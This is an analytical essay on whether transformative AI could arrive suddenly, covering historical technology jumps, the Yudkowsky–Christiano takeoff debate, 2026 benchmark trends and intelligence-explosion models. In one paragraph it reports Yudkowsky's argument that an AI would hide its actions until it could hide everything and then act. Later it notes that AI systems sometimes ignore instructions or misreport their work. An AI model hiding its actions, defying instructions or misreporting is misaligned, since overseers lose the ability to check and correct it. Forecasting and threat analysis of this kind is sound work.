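| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
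| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Several of these changed very little. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and it lost money for years. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a long document sooner. Germany built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians. Some famous inventions, on the other hand, caused no clear jump. Penicillin caused no clear sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, and the printing press mainly sped up the growth of book production, cutting its doubling time from 104 years to 43. Only a few events on the list, nuclear weapons above all, plausibly also changed the world suddenly.

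### The Atlantic flight and the bomb

Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic, and their record speed had risen slowly for about eighty years. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at 106 knots, roughly four times the liners' record. If that gain of some 80 knots equals 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, liners had been getting faster by less than a quarter of a knot a year.

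Aircraft had become fast gradually. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach 30 miles an hour in 1903, about the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace notes that if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a jump. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was some 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, and when one finally had the range, the record reflected all that extra speed at once.

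Missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to beat aeroplanes by centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

The atomic bomb was less predictable. Per unit of weight, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT to twice its power over about a thousand years, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another eleven doublings. At the old pace, that would have taken more than five thousand years. Using fuller data, AI Impacts estimated that the jump equaled about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

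Physicists discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction, only shortly before they built the first nuclear weapons. A bomb was worth an enormous effort as soon as they understood that it was possible, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A bomb also needs a critical mass of material to sustain the chain reaction and explode. There may have been no jump in explosive power per dollar, however. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons did better than ordinary bombs on this measure, although its evidence is weak.

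### From a hand-picked list to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends because someone already suspected a jump, so it treats 32% as a loose upper bound on the chance that a technology picked at random would have one. A weaker bias runs the other way, because AI Impacts studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

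The 32% also covers the whole recorded history of each trend, in some cases thousands of years. The average trend had about 0.001 large robust jumps a year, which gives a 2.4% chance of one over the 24 years used earlier with Laplace's rule. Most of the jumps came after 1800, which could reflect a higher modern rate or better records.

A separate estimate avoids hand-picking by using a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. The estimate's author read up on 50 technologies and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. The author guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the 50.

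An AI Impacts researcher objected that the 32% and the 24% measure different things. The 32% is the share of promising, well-documented trends that passed the final test, while the 24% is the share of all technologies that look promising after a quick reading. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies that the author considered likely big jumps and confirmed three. At that rate, about five of the twelve would be confirmed, or 10% of the list, so the author's guess looks reasonable. With only seven cases, though, the true figure could easily be half or double that.

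The researcher also pointed out that a field as broad as robotics contains many separate trends, so a jump is more likely somewhere in the field than in any one trend. AI is also a broad field, so a jump somewhere in AI is much more likely than a jump in the ability that matters most.

The separate estimate assumes a 10% chance that a technology is of the kind that jumps, and about a 1% chance each year that a technology of that kind will jump. Together these give a 2% chance of a jump over 24 years, similar to the figure from AI Impacts' data. For AI, the estimate uses 30% and 2% instead, partly because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, might have been a jump. This gives about 12% over 24 years, but the higher inputs are based on intuition.

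How often jumps occur also depends on the kind of measure. Grace separates the features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to its purpose or value. The 16 product features had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting the less certain ones, and the other 22 measures had 0.7. An engineer can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others, as the builders of the Paris Gun sacrificed accuracy and payload for range. Economic output is much harder to raise this way. If AI follows this pattern, jumps should be more common in particular skills than in the total value of what AI does.

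### Arguments that AI is an exception

Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced a list of arguments that AI is unusually likely to jump. She found none of them very compelling, but she suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed.

The best-known argument that AI could jump suddenly compares humans with chimpanzees. The two have similar brains and separated about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, yet only humans build power stations. If a small change to an ape's brain made that difference, a small change to an AI system might also greatly increase its abilities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* scales seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared to about one year of AI's history.

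The comparison assumes that evolution and AI companies search in similar ways. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, so easy improvements at it could go unused for millions of years. Companies are trying to make AI useful and will adopt such improvements as soon as they find them. AI Impacts adds that people may owe their success less to cleverer individual brains than to language and shared knowledge. Even so, the human case shows that a few changes to a design can unlock many abilities at once, though not how likely a laboratory is to miss all the useful intermediate designs.

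AI could jump if intelligence rests on one simple idea, because researchers would find that idea in a single step and it would be very valuable. But people have discovered many simple and valuable things, and large jumps are still uncommon, so the argument works only if intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions. Nobody has shown that it is. If today's methods already contain the idea, only more computing power and adjustment are missing, and those would normally bring gradual progress.

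Spare hardware is another possible cause of a jump. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so a company that had just trained the first AGI could immediately run a huge number of copies. This would be a jump only if the machines hadn't been doing comparable work before. If last month's system was nearly as good, the new copies would just replace slightly worse ones already running on the same machines. Spare hardware can therefore enlarge a jump that has some other cause, but it can't easily start one.

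Another argument is that progress could jump when a machine gains the last skill it needs to do a whole job. A car can't replace a human driver until it is good enough at every part of driving, including the part that is hardest to automate. By then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could improve abruptly when such cars spread. AI Impacts objected that machines replace older ways of doing things all the time without large jumps, and that people can often use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do when they navigate by computer.

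The group's later findings weaken the first part of that objection. Aeroplanes and missiles at first lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, and once they had it, their speed suddenly counted. Four of the ten large robust events came from the Atlantic speed trends, and at least two of the four fit this pattern. The pattern also fits AI systems that are much faster than people at most steps of a job but unreliable at one or two. Of these arguments, this one has the most historical support.

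Finally, an AI below some threshold might be almost worthless, while one just above it is extremely valuable. AI Impacts answers with the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times as useful when its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make such a gun, so bullet speed would jump but value for money would not. This argument assumes that manufacturers foresee the threshold. It also covers only value for money, and in 1945 explosive power per dollar mattered less than the fact that one aircraft could destroy a city.

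### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano argued directly about thresholds in September 2021. Yudkowsky, who had defended the idea of sudden takeoff since at least 2008, answered Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* line by line, and the two then debated it in a chat room.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world almost as much. If a company could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by spending half as much on an AI that would only transform it. Takeoff should therefore be slow by his definition, meaning that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one.

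Yudkowsky accepts that people will always find some precursor in hindsight but rejects the second premise. He argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than a tenth of the effect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in how well computers played Go. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

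He also sees thresholds outside the technology. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if most of the delay is bureaucratic. An AI has reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, and to act once it can hide everything. He mainly expects the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, without the years of very rapid growth that Christiano predicts.

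Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to a lack of interest in Go programs, which left too few people working on them to fill in the intermediate steps. He expects fewer such surprises once companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI.

They also disagree about what to measure. GPT-3 roughly continued the existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. Critics reply that nobody could have used that trend to work out when the models would become useful. Yudkowsky sees little use in a smooth trend that can't be used to predict when dangerous abilities will arrive. Christiano says he would predict gradual progress on other measures too, such as jobs done or money earned, and asks for a better measure if those are wrong.

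The history of flight partly supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. The speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped when aeroplanes reached the necessary range, as Yudkowsky would expect. But armies had used aeroplanes throughout the First World War, so aviation as a whole was valuable well before any aircraft could cross an ocean, as Christiano would expect. The main question for AI is whether a system that can do 95% of a scientist's work is already very valuable, as short-range bombers were, or whether most of the value depends on the remaining 5%.

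Both men hold less absolute positions than their argument suggests. Christiano gave about a one-third chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own test. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a slow takeoff at 69%, about four points lower than before the debate. A fast takeoff in this sense would almost certainly meet the two-year threshold for sudden onset, and some slow takeoffs would too. Christiano's one-third is therefore closer to a minimum than to a central estimate of the chance that transformative AI comes suddenly, and it is several times the historical rate of large jumps.

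### The record to late 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In its September 2026 data, the best score rose 14 points a year since September 2024, and about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra.

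The index sped up without a large jump. At the old rate, it would have reached its September 2026 level about two years later, and that lead built up over more than two years. A ten-year jump at the current rate would require a single model to add about 150 points, more than three times the whole gain since GPT-4. Speeding up without a jump is unusual in AI Impacts' collection, where fourteen of the fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply had a jump at the same time as at least one such change.

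Another measure is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A jump in this measure would now be hard to detect, because the best models have reached 16 hours, and METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above that are unreliable with its current tasks.

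Progress on one benchmark looks far more abrupt. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at release was 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

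The last step is a small jump by AI Impacts' method. Scores had risen by about 7 points a month between March and July. Astra then added 32.5 points in about six weeks, which would have taken more than four months at that rate, so it was roughly three months ahead of the trend. But that trend rests on only two earlier scores, and a test capped at 100% could not have shown a ten-year jump when scores were rising so quickly.

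Astra's score also depended heavily on the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and manages what it remembers. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with another that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Better memory management can be a real advance, but the 37-point difference shows how sensitive one benchmark can be to the software around the model.

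A jump in general ability should raise scores on many unrelated tests at once. Epoch AI's index shows no such rise, since Astra's score is close to the existing trend. But the index averages many skills, so it could miss an important threshold: a system could gain the last skill it needed to do a whole job without its score rising much. Similarly, an aeroplane's average performance would barely have changed when it became able to cross the Atlantic.

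Spending on AI is now closer to the level at which Christiano expected jumps to become rarer. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that the four companies' planned capital spending was up 77% in a year, though not all of it is for AI. So far the index has behaved as Christiano expected, with no large jump. This supports him only slightly, because Yudkowsky also expects steady progress until shortly before the end, though a large jump would have been strong evidence against Christiano. The two found it hard to name events on which they disagreed. They eventually bet on when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but their probabilities were too close for the result to settle much.

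## Fast onset without a jump: AI that speeds up AI research

Transformative AI could arrive suddenly even if no AI system were far ahead of the one before it. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If they did all of it, better AI would speed up research, and faster research would produce better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an acceleration of AI progress in which years of advances happen in months or less. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate their own research.

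The paper focuses on software (algorithms, data and code) because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips first require years of manufacturing and construction.

### The loop as an equation

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software. If *A* doubles, the same computers can, for example, run twice as many equally good AI systems. Let *E* stand for the amount of research labour. In a standard economic model of innovation, the growth rate of *A* is

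E^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress; if it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed staff, *E* stays the same as *A* rises, so growth slows. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

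Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same machines, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate becomes c × A^(λ − β), where *c* is a constant. Writing *e* for λ − β and multiplying by *A* gives the speed at which software improves:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + e).

If *e* is positive, every improvement raises the growth rate. If *e* is zero, growth continues at a steady rate, and if *e* is negative, growth fades.

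Researchers usually express the same condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which is above 1 exactly when *e* is positive. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If research input had been doubling every twelve months and efficiency every eight, *r* would be 1.5. Once AI does the research, a doubling of research would yield one and a half doublings of software efficiency and therefore of the workforce, which is more than it takes to find the next, harder set of ideas. If *r* were 0.8, each round of improvement would add less research capacity than the next round requires, and progress would slow even with every researcher automated.

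The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. AI systems have used around 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day, so OpenAI's computers could do the work of some 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies currently employ. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. A workforce this large would guarantee a faster start, but whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on *r*.

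### What the data imply about r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Ho and Whitfill published in 2025 for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Ho and Whitfill measured output by training efficiency, which rises when the same performance takes less computing power. They measured research labour by counting the distinct authors who had published in each subfield.

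The central estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for the remaining subfield is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language model interval lies entirely above 1.

Counting authors is a crude way to measure labour, since important ideas often come from neighbouring fields. The estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, more capable AI adds more labour than the equation accounts for, which would also raise *r*.

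Growth in computing power biases the estimates the other way. Software improved while computing power grew, so some gains credited to software may have depended on bigger machines. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps far more in large systems than in small ones. This bias seems the most serious, because a software-only explosion would run on a nearly fixed stock of computers, and none of the historical data come from such a period.

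Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the simple model's assumption that all research labour is interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli splits progress into efficiency, the amount of research AI gets out of each unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

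The efficiency of AI on a fixed task has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two growth rates gives an estimated return of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimated return for capability is further above 1, at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence.

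The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Together, the estimates put *r* close enough to 1 that neither acceleration nor fading would be surprising.

### Ten times the pace in about 15 months

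To see how quickly the loop could speed up, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and therefore *r* of about 1.39 and *e* of about 0.39. They start from recent estimates that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months.

Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take a little over 17 months in total.

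| Doublings completed | Software quality, compared with the start | Months since the start | Pace of progress, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 128 times | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

At ten times the original pace, a year of today's progress takes about five weeks.

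The equation can also be solved directly. If the growth rate starts at *g*, then after *t* months it is

g / (1 − e × g × t).

With a doubling time of 4.5 months, *g* is 0.154 a month, and the growth rate reaches ten times that after 0.9 / (0.39 × 0.154), or 15 months. This is shorter than 17 months because the growth rate starts rising immediately, so even the first doubling takes less than 4.5 months. At 16.7 months, the formula gives infinite growth. Chan and colleagues treat that as a sign that the model has broken down, since some problems have to be solved in order and machines can only work so fast.

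Most of the acceleration comes near the end. When the pace reaches ten times its starting value, software has improved about 370-fold, which would have taken a little over three years at the old rate. Software is then less than two years ahead of the old trend, well short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for. Someone who compared only the level of AI with the trend would see a modest lead, even though what used to be a year's progress now takes five weeks.

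The timing is very sensitive to *r*. With β held at 1.01, the direct solution reaches a tenfold pace after about six and a half months if *r* is 1.89, the language model estimate. It takes about 22 months at 1.26, the computer vision estimate, and about seven years at Tadepalli's 1.07. Reaching a tenfold pace within two years of full automation requires an *r* of at least about 1.25.

The averaged value of λ, 1.40, is also questionable. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, but economists normally set λ at 1 or less because they assume researchers get in each other's way. Keeping *r* at 1.39 but lowering λ to 1 reduces *e* to 0.28 and delays the tenfold pace from 15 months to 21. That would still be sudden, but it leaves less room for further delay.

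### A minimum time for each round

In the equation, software improves continuously and each gain speeds up research immediately, but real improvements come in rounds. In each round, a company has to design a change, test it, often train a new model, and start using the result. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

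Suppose each round takes three months and brings a larger gain than the last. The first round doubles *A*, the second quadruples it, and the third multiplies it by sixteen. *A* then grows faster than any exponential curve. But only four rounds fit into a year, and each multiplies *A* by a finite number, so *A* can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains.

It could do so only if the rounds kept shortening quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers and double their speed in two years, the faster researchers need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the rounds instead shrank to a half, a third and a quarter of the first round's length, and so on, their total length would grow without limit and *A* would stay finite at every date.

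Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Adjusting the software around a model can take seconds, but this soon stops helping on its own. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He expects the growth rate to climb as AI shortens each generation, then level off once generations can't get any shorter, leaving fast but steady exponential growth. Finally, he expects the growth rate to fall as software nears its limits.

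This rules out infinite progress, but a transformation could still be sudden. A loop that made research ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating would produce a decade of progress every year. If rounds stayed at three months, however, only eight would fit into two years, so a sudden transformation would require large gains in each round. Smaller gains would be enough if rounds took one month, because twenty-four would fit into the same period. How far companies can shorten a round may therefore matter as much as *r*.

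### From a single date to a range of dates

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an old warning about curves that reach infinity. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but the population was still finite a month before that date.

Li and colleagues keep the values that Chan and colleagues used but let improvements arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies *A* by the same factor, and the better the software, the sooner the next improvement tends to come. The model's "explosion" is the moment when *A* becomes infinite. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and do not forecast AI development.

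They also ask how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table gives the results in months for improvements of different sizes.

| Each improvement raises *A* by | Average explosion date | Middle 90% of dates | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
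| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small steps, the date is fairly predictable, and the observer has ten months' notice. With a few big steps, the date could fall anywhere within several years, and the observer typically gets only weeks or days of notice. Big steps also make a very early explosion more likely. The chance of one within a year is under 1% if each step is a 10% improvement and 14% if each step is a doubling.

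These detection times are optimistic because they assume an observer who knows the original rate of progress and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, and who sees every improvement when it happens. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that an observer who didn't know the original rate would need about 60% more improvements to reach the same confidence.

Outsiders see much less. They see model releases and papers, and often can't tell which contain real advances. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and within a day three had to be withdrawn because of a sign error. The test also doesn't account for the possibility that progress speeds up for a while and then stops. Ord points out that measurements over a limited period can't show whether acceleration will continue without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

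Uncertainty about *r* widens the range of possible dates much more than random timing does. Using a distribution that matches the computer vision interval, Li and colleagues find a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median time to an explosion is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. On the same distribution, *r* has about an even chance of exceeding 1.25, the level needed for a tenfold pace within two years. All these figures assume that AI has already taken over AI research completely and that nothing else slows it down.

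### What could slow the loop

Researchers usually test a new training method by training a model with it, which takes computing power. According to Whitfill and Wu, as summarised by Chan and colleagues, a software-only explosion can't happen if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Millions of automated researchers would then spend most of their time waiting for computing power. More efficient software wouldn't solve this, because it would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor.

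Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at this or find improvements that need no experiments. But small experiments may reveal little about methods that work only at the largest scale. Published estimates of how well research labour can replace computing range from not at all to quite easily. Tadepalli's simulations leave out the computing bottleneck, so the 49% does not account for it. A shortage of computing for experiments seems the obstacle most likely to prevent an explosion that the estimates of *r* would otherwise support.

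A shortage of data looks less likely to stop the loop. Text on the internet will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, but recent gains in mathematics and programming have come largely from models that attempt problems themselves and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research, where a system can change training code, run it and measure the result, better than it suits biology, where experiments are slow and expensive. The loop might therefore produce systems that are extraordinarily good at programming but much weaker wherever answers are hard to check. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at tasks without a clear way to score the answer.

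Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI did 99% of the work a thousand times faster and people did the remaining 1% at the old speed, the whole process could run at most about 91 times as fast, and speeding up the AI's share further would hardly help. Research can keep accelerating only if automation keeps shrinking the human share. Davidson and three co-authors showed in 2026 that an explosion is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware research. Their result is theoretical, and nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

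Tadepalli estimates capability growth from the length of tasks that AI can complete, and finds it fast enough in 85% of simulations. The estimate assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, and it uses METR's tasks to work out how much research consists of long tasks. On those assumptions, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human-only work each time the length of tasks it can complete doubles. But many research projects are far longer than METR's tasks, and a system could master all of METR's tasks and still lack originality or the ability to keep learning from experience. For both reasons, the evidence on capability is weaker than the 85% figure implies.

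Training a frontier model can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time between model generations unless companies find a way around it. They can repeatedly improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient methods shorten the training needed to reach a given level of capability. Nobody knows how much time either approach can save.

Li and colleagues studied a version of the loop in which each improvement helps research only after a fixed delay. Even a short delay prevents *A* from becoming infinite, which agrees with Ord's result. With a three-month delay and the earlier value of *r*, the number of completed doublings of *A* eventually doubles about every six months, so software that had doubled twenty times would have doubled forty times about half a year later. Long training runs would delay such an explosion but would not necessarily make it slow.

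### Where the loop stands in late 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI instead measured how long its coding agents ran, which by mid-August was 3.1 working days for every working day of its human staff.

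None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. An agent can run all day on a task that fails, and code is only one part of research. Anthropic's 26% comes closest, because the company divided its work into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by the staff time they took. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any staff time and the rest went on as before, the same staff could finish about 35% more research. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the remaining 74%, or smaller, since people have to supervise and correct it. Outsiders can't check the 26% figure, because Anthropic has published only the totals, not the ratings for each kind of task.

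There is better evidence that AI can do particular research tasks. It has outperformed human experts on one problem in AI safety, and in some settings it predicts more accurately than they do which research ideas will work. An automated system has also produced a paper, from initial idea to finished text, that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes ignore instructions or misreport what they have done, so someone has to check their work.

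*The economics of recursive self-improvement*, published by Cunningham and eight co-authors in July 2026, is the most direct assessment of whether AI alone could keep progress accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. According to Chan and colleagues, the analysis indicates that the gains from automation were not yet large enough for this, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

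The companies' figures are consistent with this account. They show very fast automation, but they don't show that AI progress is now self-reinforcing. Much of the recent progress depends on increases in computing power, and a software-only explosion would have to happen without them.

If the length of task that AI can complete keeps growing as fast as it has since 2024, then by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to do research projects that take a person several months. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative but think that full automation of AI research within a few years deserves to be taken seriously. Running a laboratory without people would require more than completing most projects of that length, and the last few percent of the work could take much longer to automate than the trend suggests.

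### From fast software to a fast-changing world

An intelligence explosion would count as sudden transformative AI only if most of its effects also reached the world within two years. An AI company could go through the whole 15-month acceleration before anyone finished building a new factory.

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. Suppose a new material takes one year to design and four years to test, approve and put into production. AI that designs it ten times as fast reduces the total from five years to 4.1. To save much more time, AI would also have to shorten the later steps or make some of them unnecessary.

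*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) illustrates the limit with a simulation. Agents search for improvements by testing hypotheses, and more intelligent agents are better at choosing which hypothesis to test. An agent that chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to find every available improvement when each test took one unit, as it might in software, and 902 units when each test took 100, as in a physical laboratory.

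The simulation assumes that intelligence can't make a test shorter, so it can't show how much AI would speed up real laboratories. A very capable AI might design quicker tests, run thousands at once or replace some with calculations. But some tests would still take time, because patients have to recover or relapse and materials have to wear out. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people at everything might not greatly speed up technology, because experiments, getting specialised materials and regulation all take time.

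A sudden transformation is more plausible where the work is already digital. A company can distribute new software worldwide in a day, although its customers may take years to reorganise around it. Governments might move faster. A state whose AI had gone through an intelligence explosion could turn a small military lead into a decisive one without waiting for new factories, most obviously in cyberattacks.

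The delays can also slow protection more than harm. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each patient.

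## Sudden catastrophes: what the record supports

It is unclear whether any event in recorded history has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so a catastrophe of that size, like transformative AI, has no undisputed precedent. Forecasters of transformative AI have only analogies with other technologies, but smaller disasters of the same kinds have happened often enough for researchers to measure how much rarer they become as they get deadlier.

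The strongest candidate for a sudden catastrophe in the historical record is the plague of Justinian. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. It gives this plague a toll of 25 to 100 million in 541 and 542, when the world population was about 213 million. Even the low figure is about 12% of humanity in two years. But Cirillo and Taleb warn that death tolls from the distant past often rest on anecdotes and vague reports, and some historians think this plague killed far fewer people.

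For the Black Death, they estimate that 75 to 200 million of the world's 392 million people died, or 19% to 51%, but over the years 1331 to 1353. Spread evenly, their middle estimate would amount to about 30 million deaths in any five-year period, or under 8% of the world's population. But the deaths were not spread evenly. Europe lost perhaps 25 to 50 million people between 1347 and 1351, or 6% to 13% of the world's population, so the deadliest epidemic on record may or may not pass the test.

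Nothing since has come as close. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people in six years, and the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% in about two years.

### Impacts and eruptions

The oldest records are geological. About 65 million years ago, an asteroid roughly ten kilometres across hit what is now Mexico and helped end the age of the dinosaurs. The smallest asteroids that might cause a worldwide famine, by filling the upper atmosphere with dust and soot, are about a kilometre across. Asteroids at least that large hit the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, which is a chance of 0.0002% a year, or 0.005% over the 24 years used in earlier sections.

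Even that estimate is too high for the coming decades, because astronomers have found more than nine in ten of the near-Earth asteroids of this size and know of none that will hit this century. Most of the remaining risk comes from the few they have missed and from comets. This is the only hazard here that people can check for in advance.

Very large eruptions are more frequent. Two in the past 100,000 years threw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, one at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago and one at Taupō in New Zealand about 26,000 years ago. Two in 100,000 years is 0.002% a year, or 0.05% over 24 years. Erosion and later deposits hide some old eruptions, so the true rate may be several times higher.

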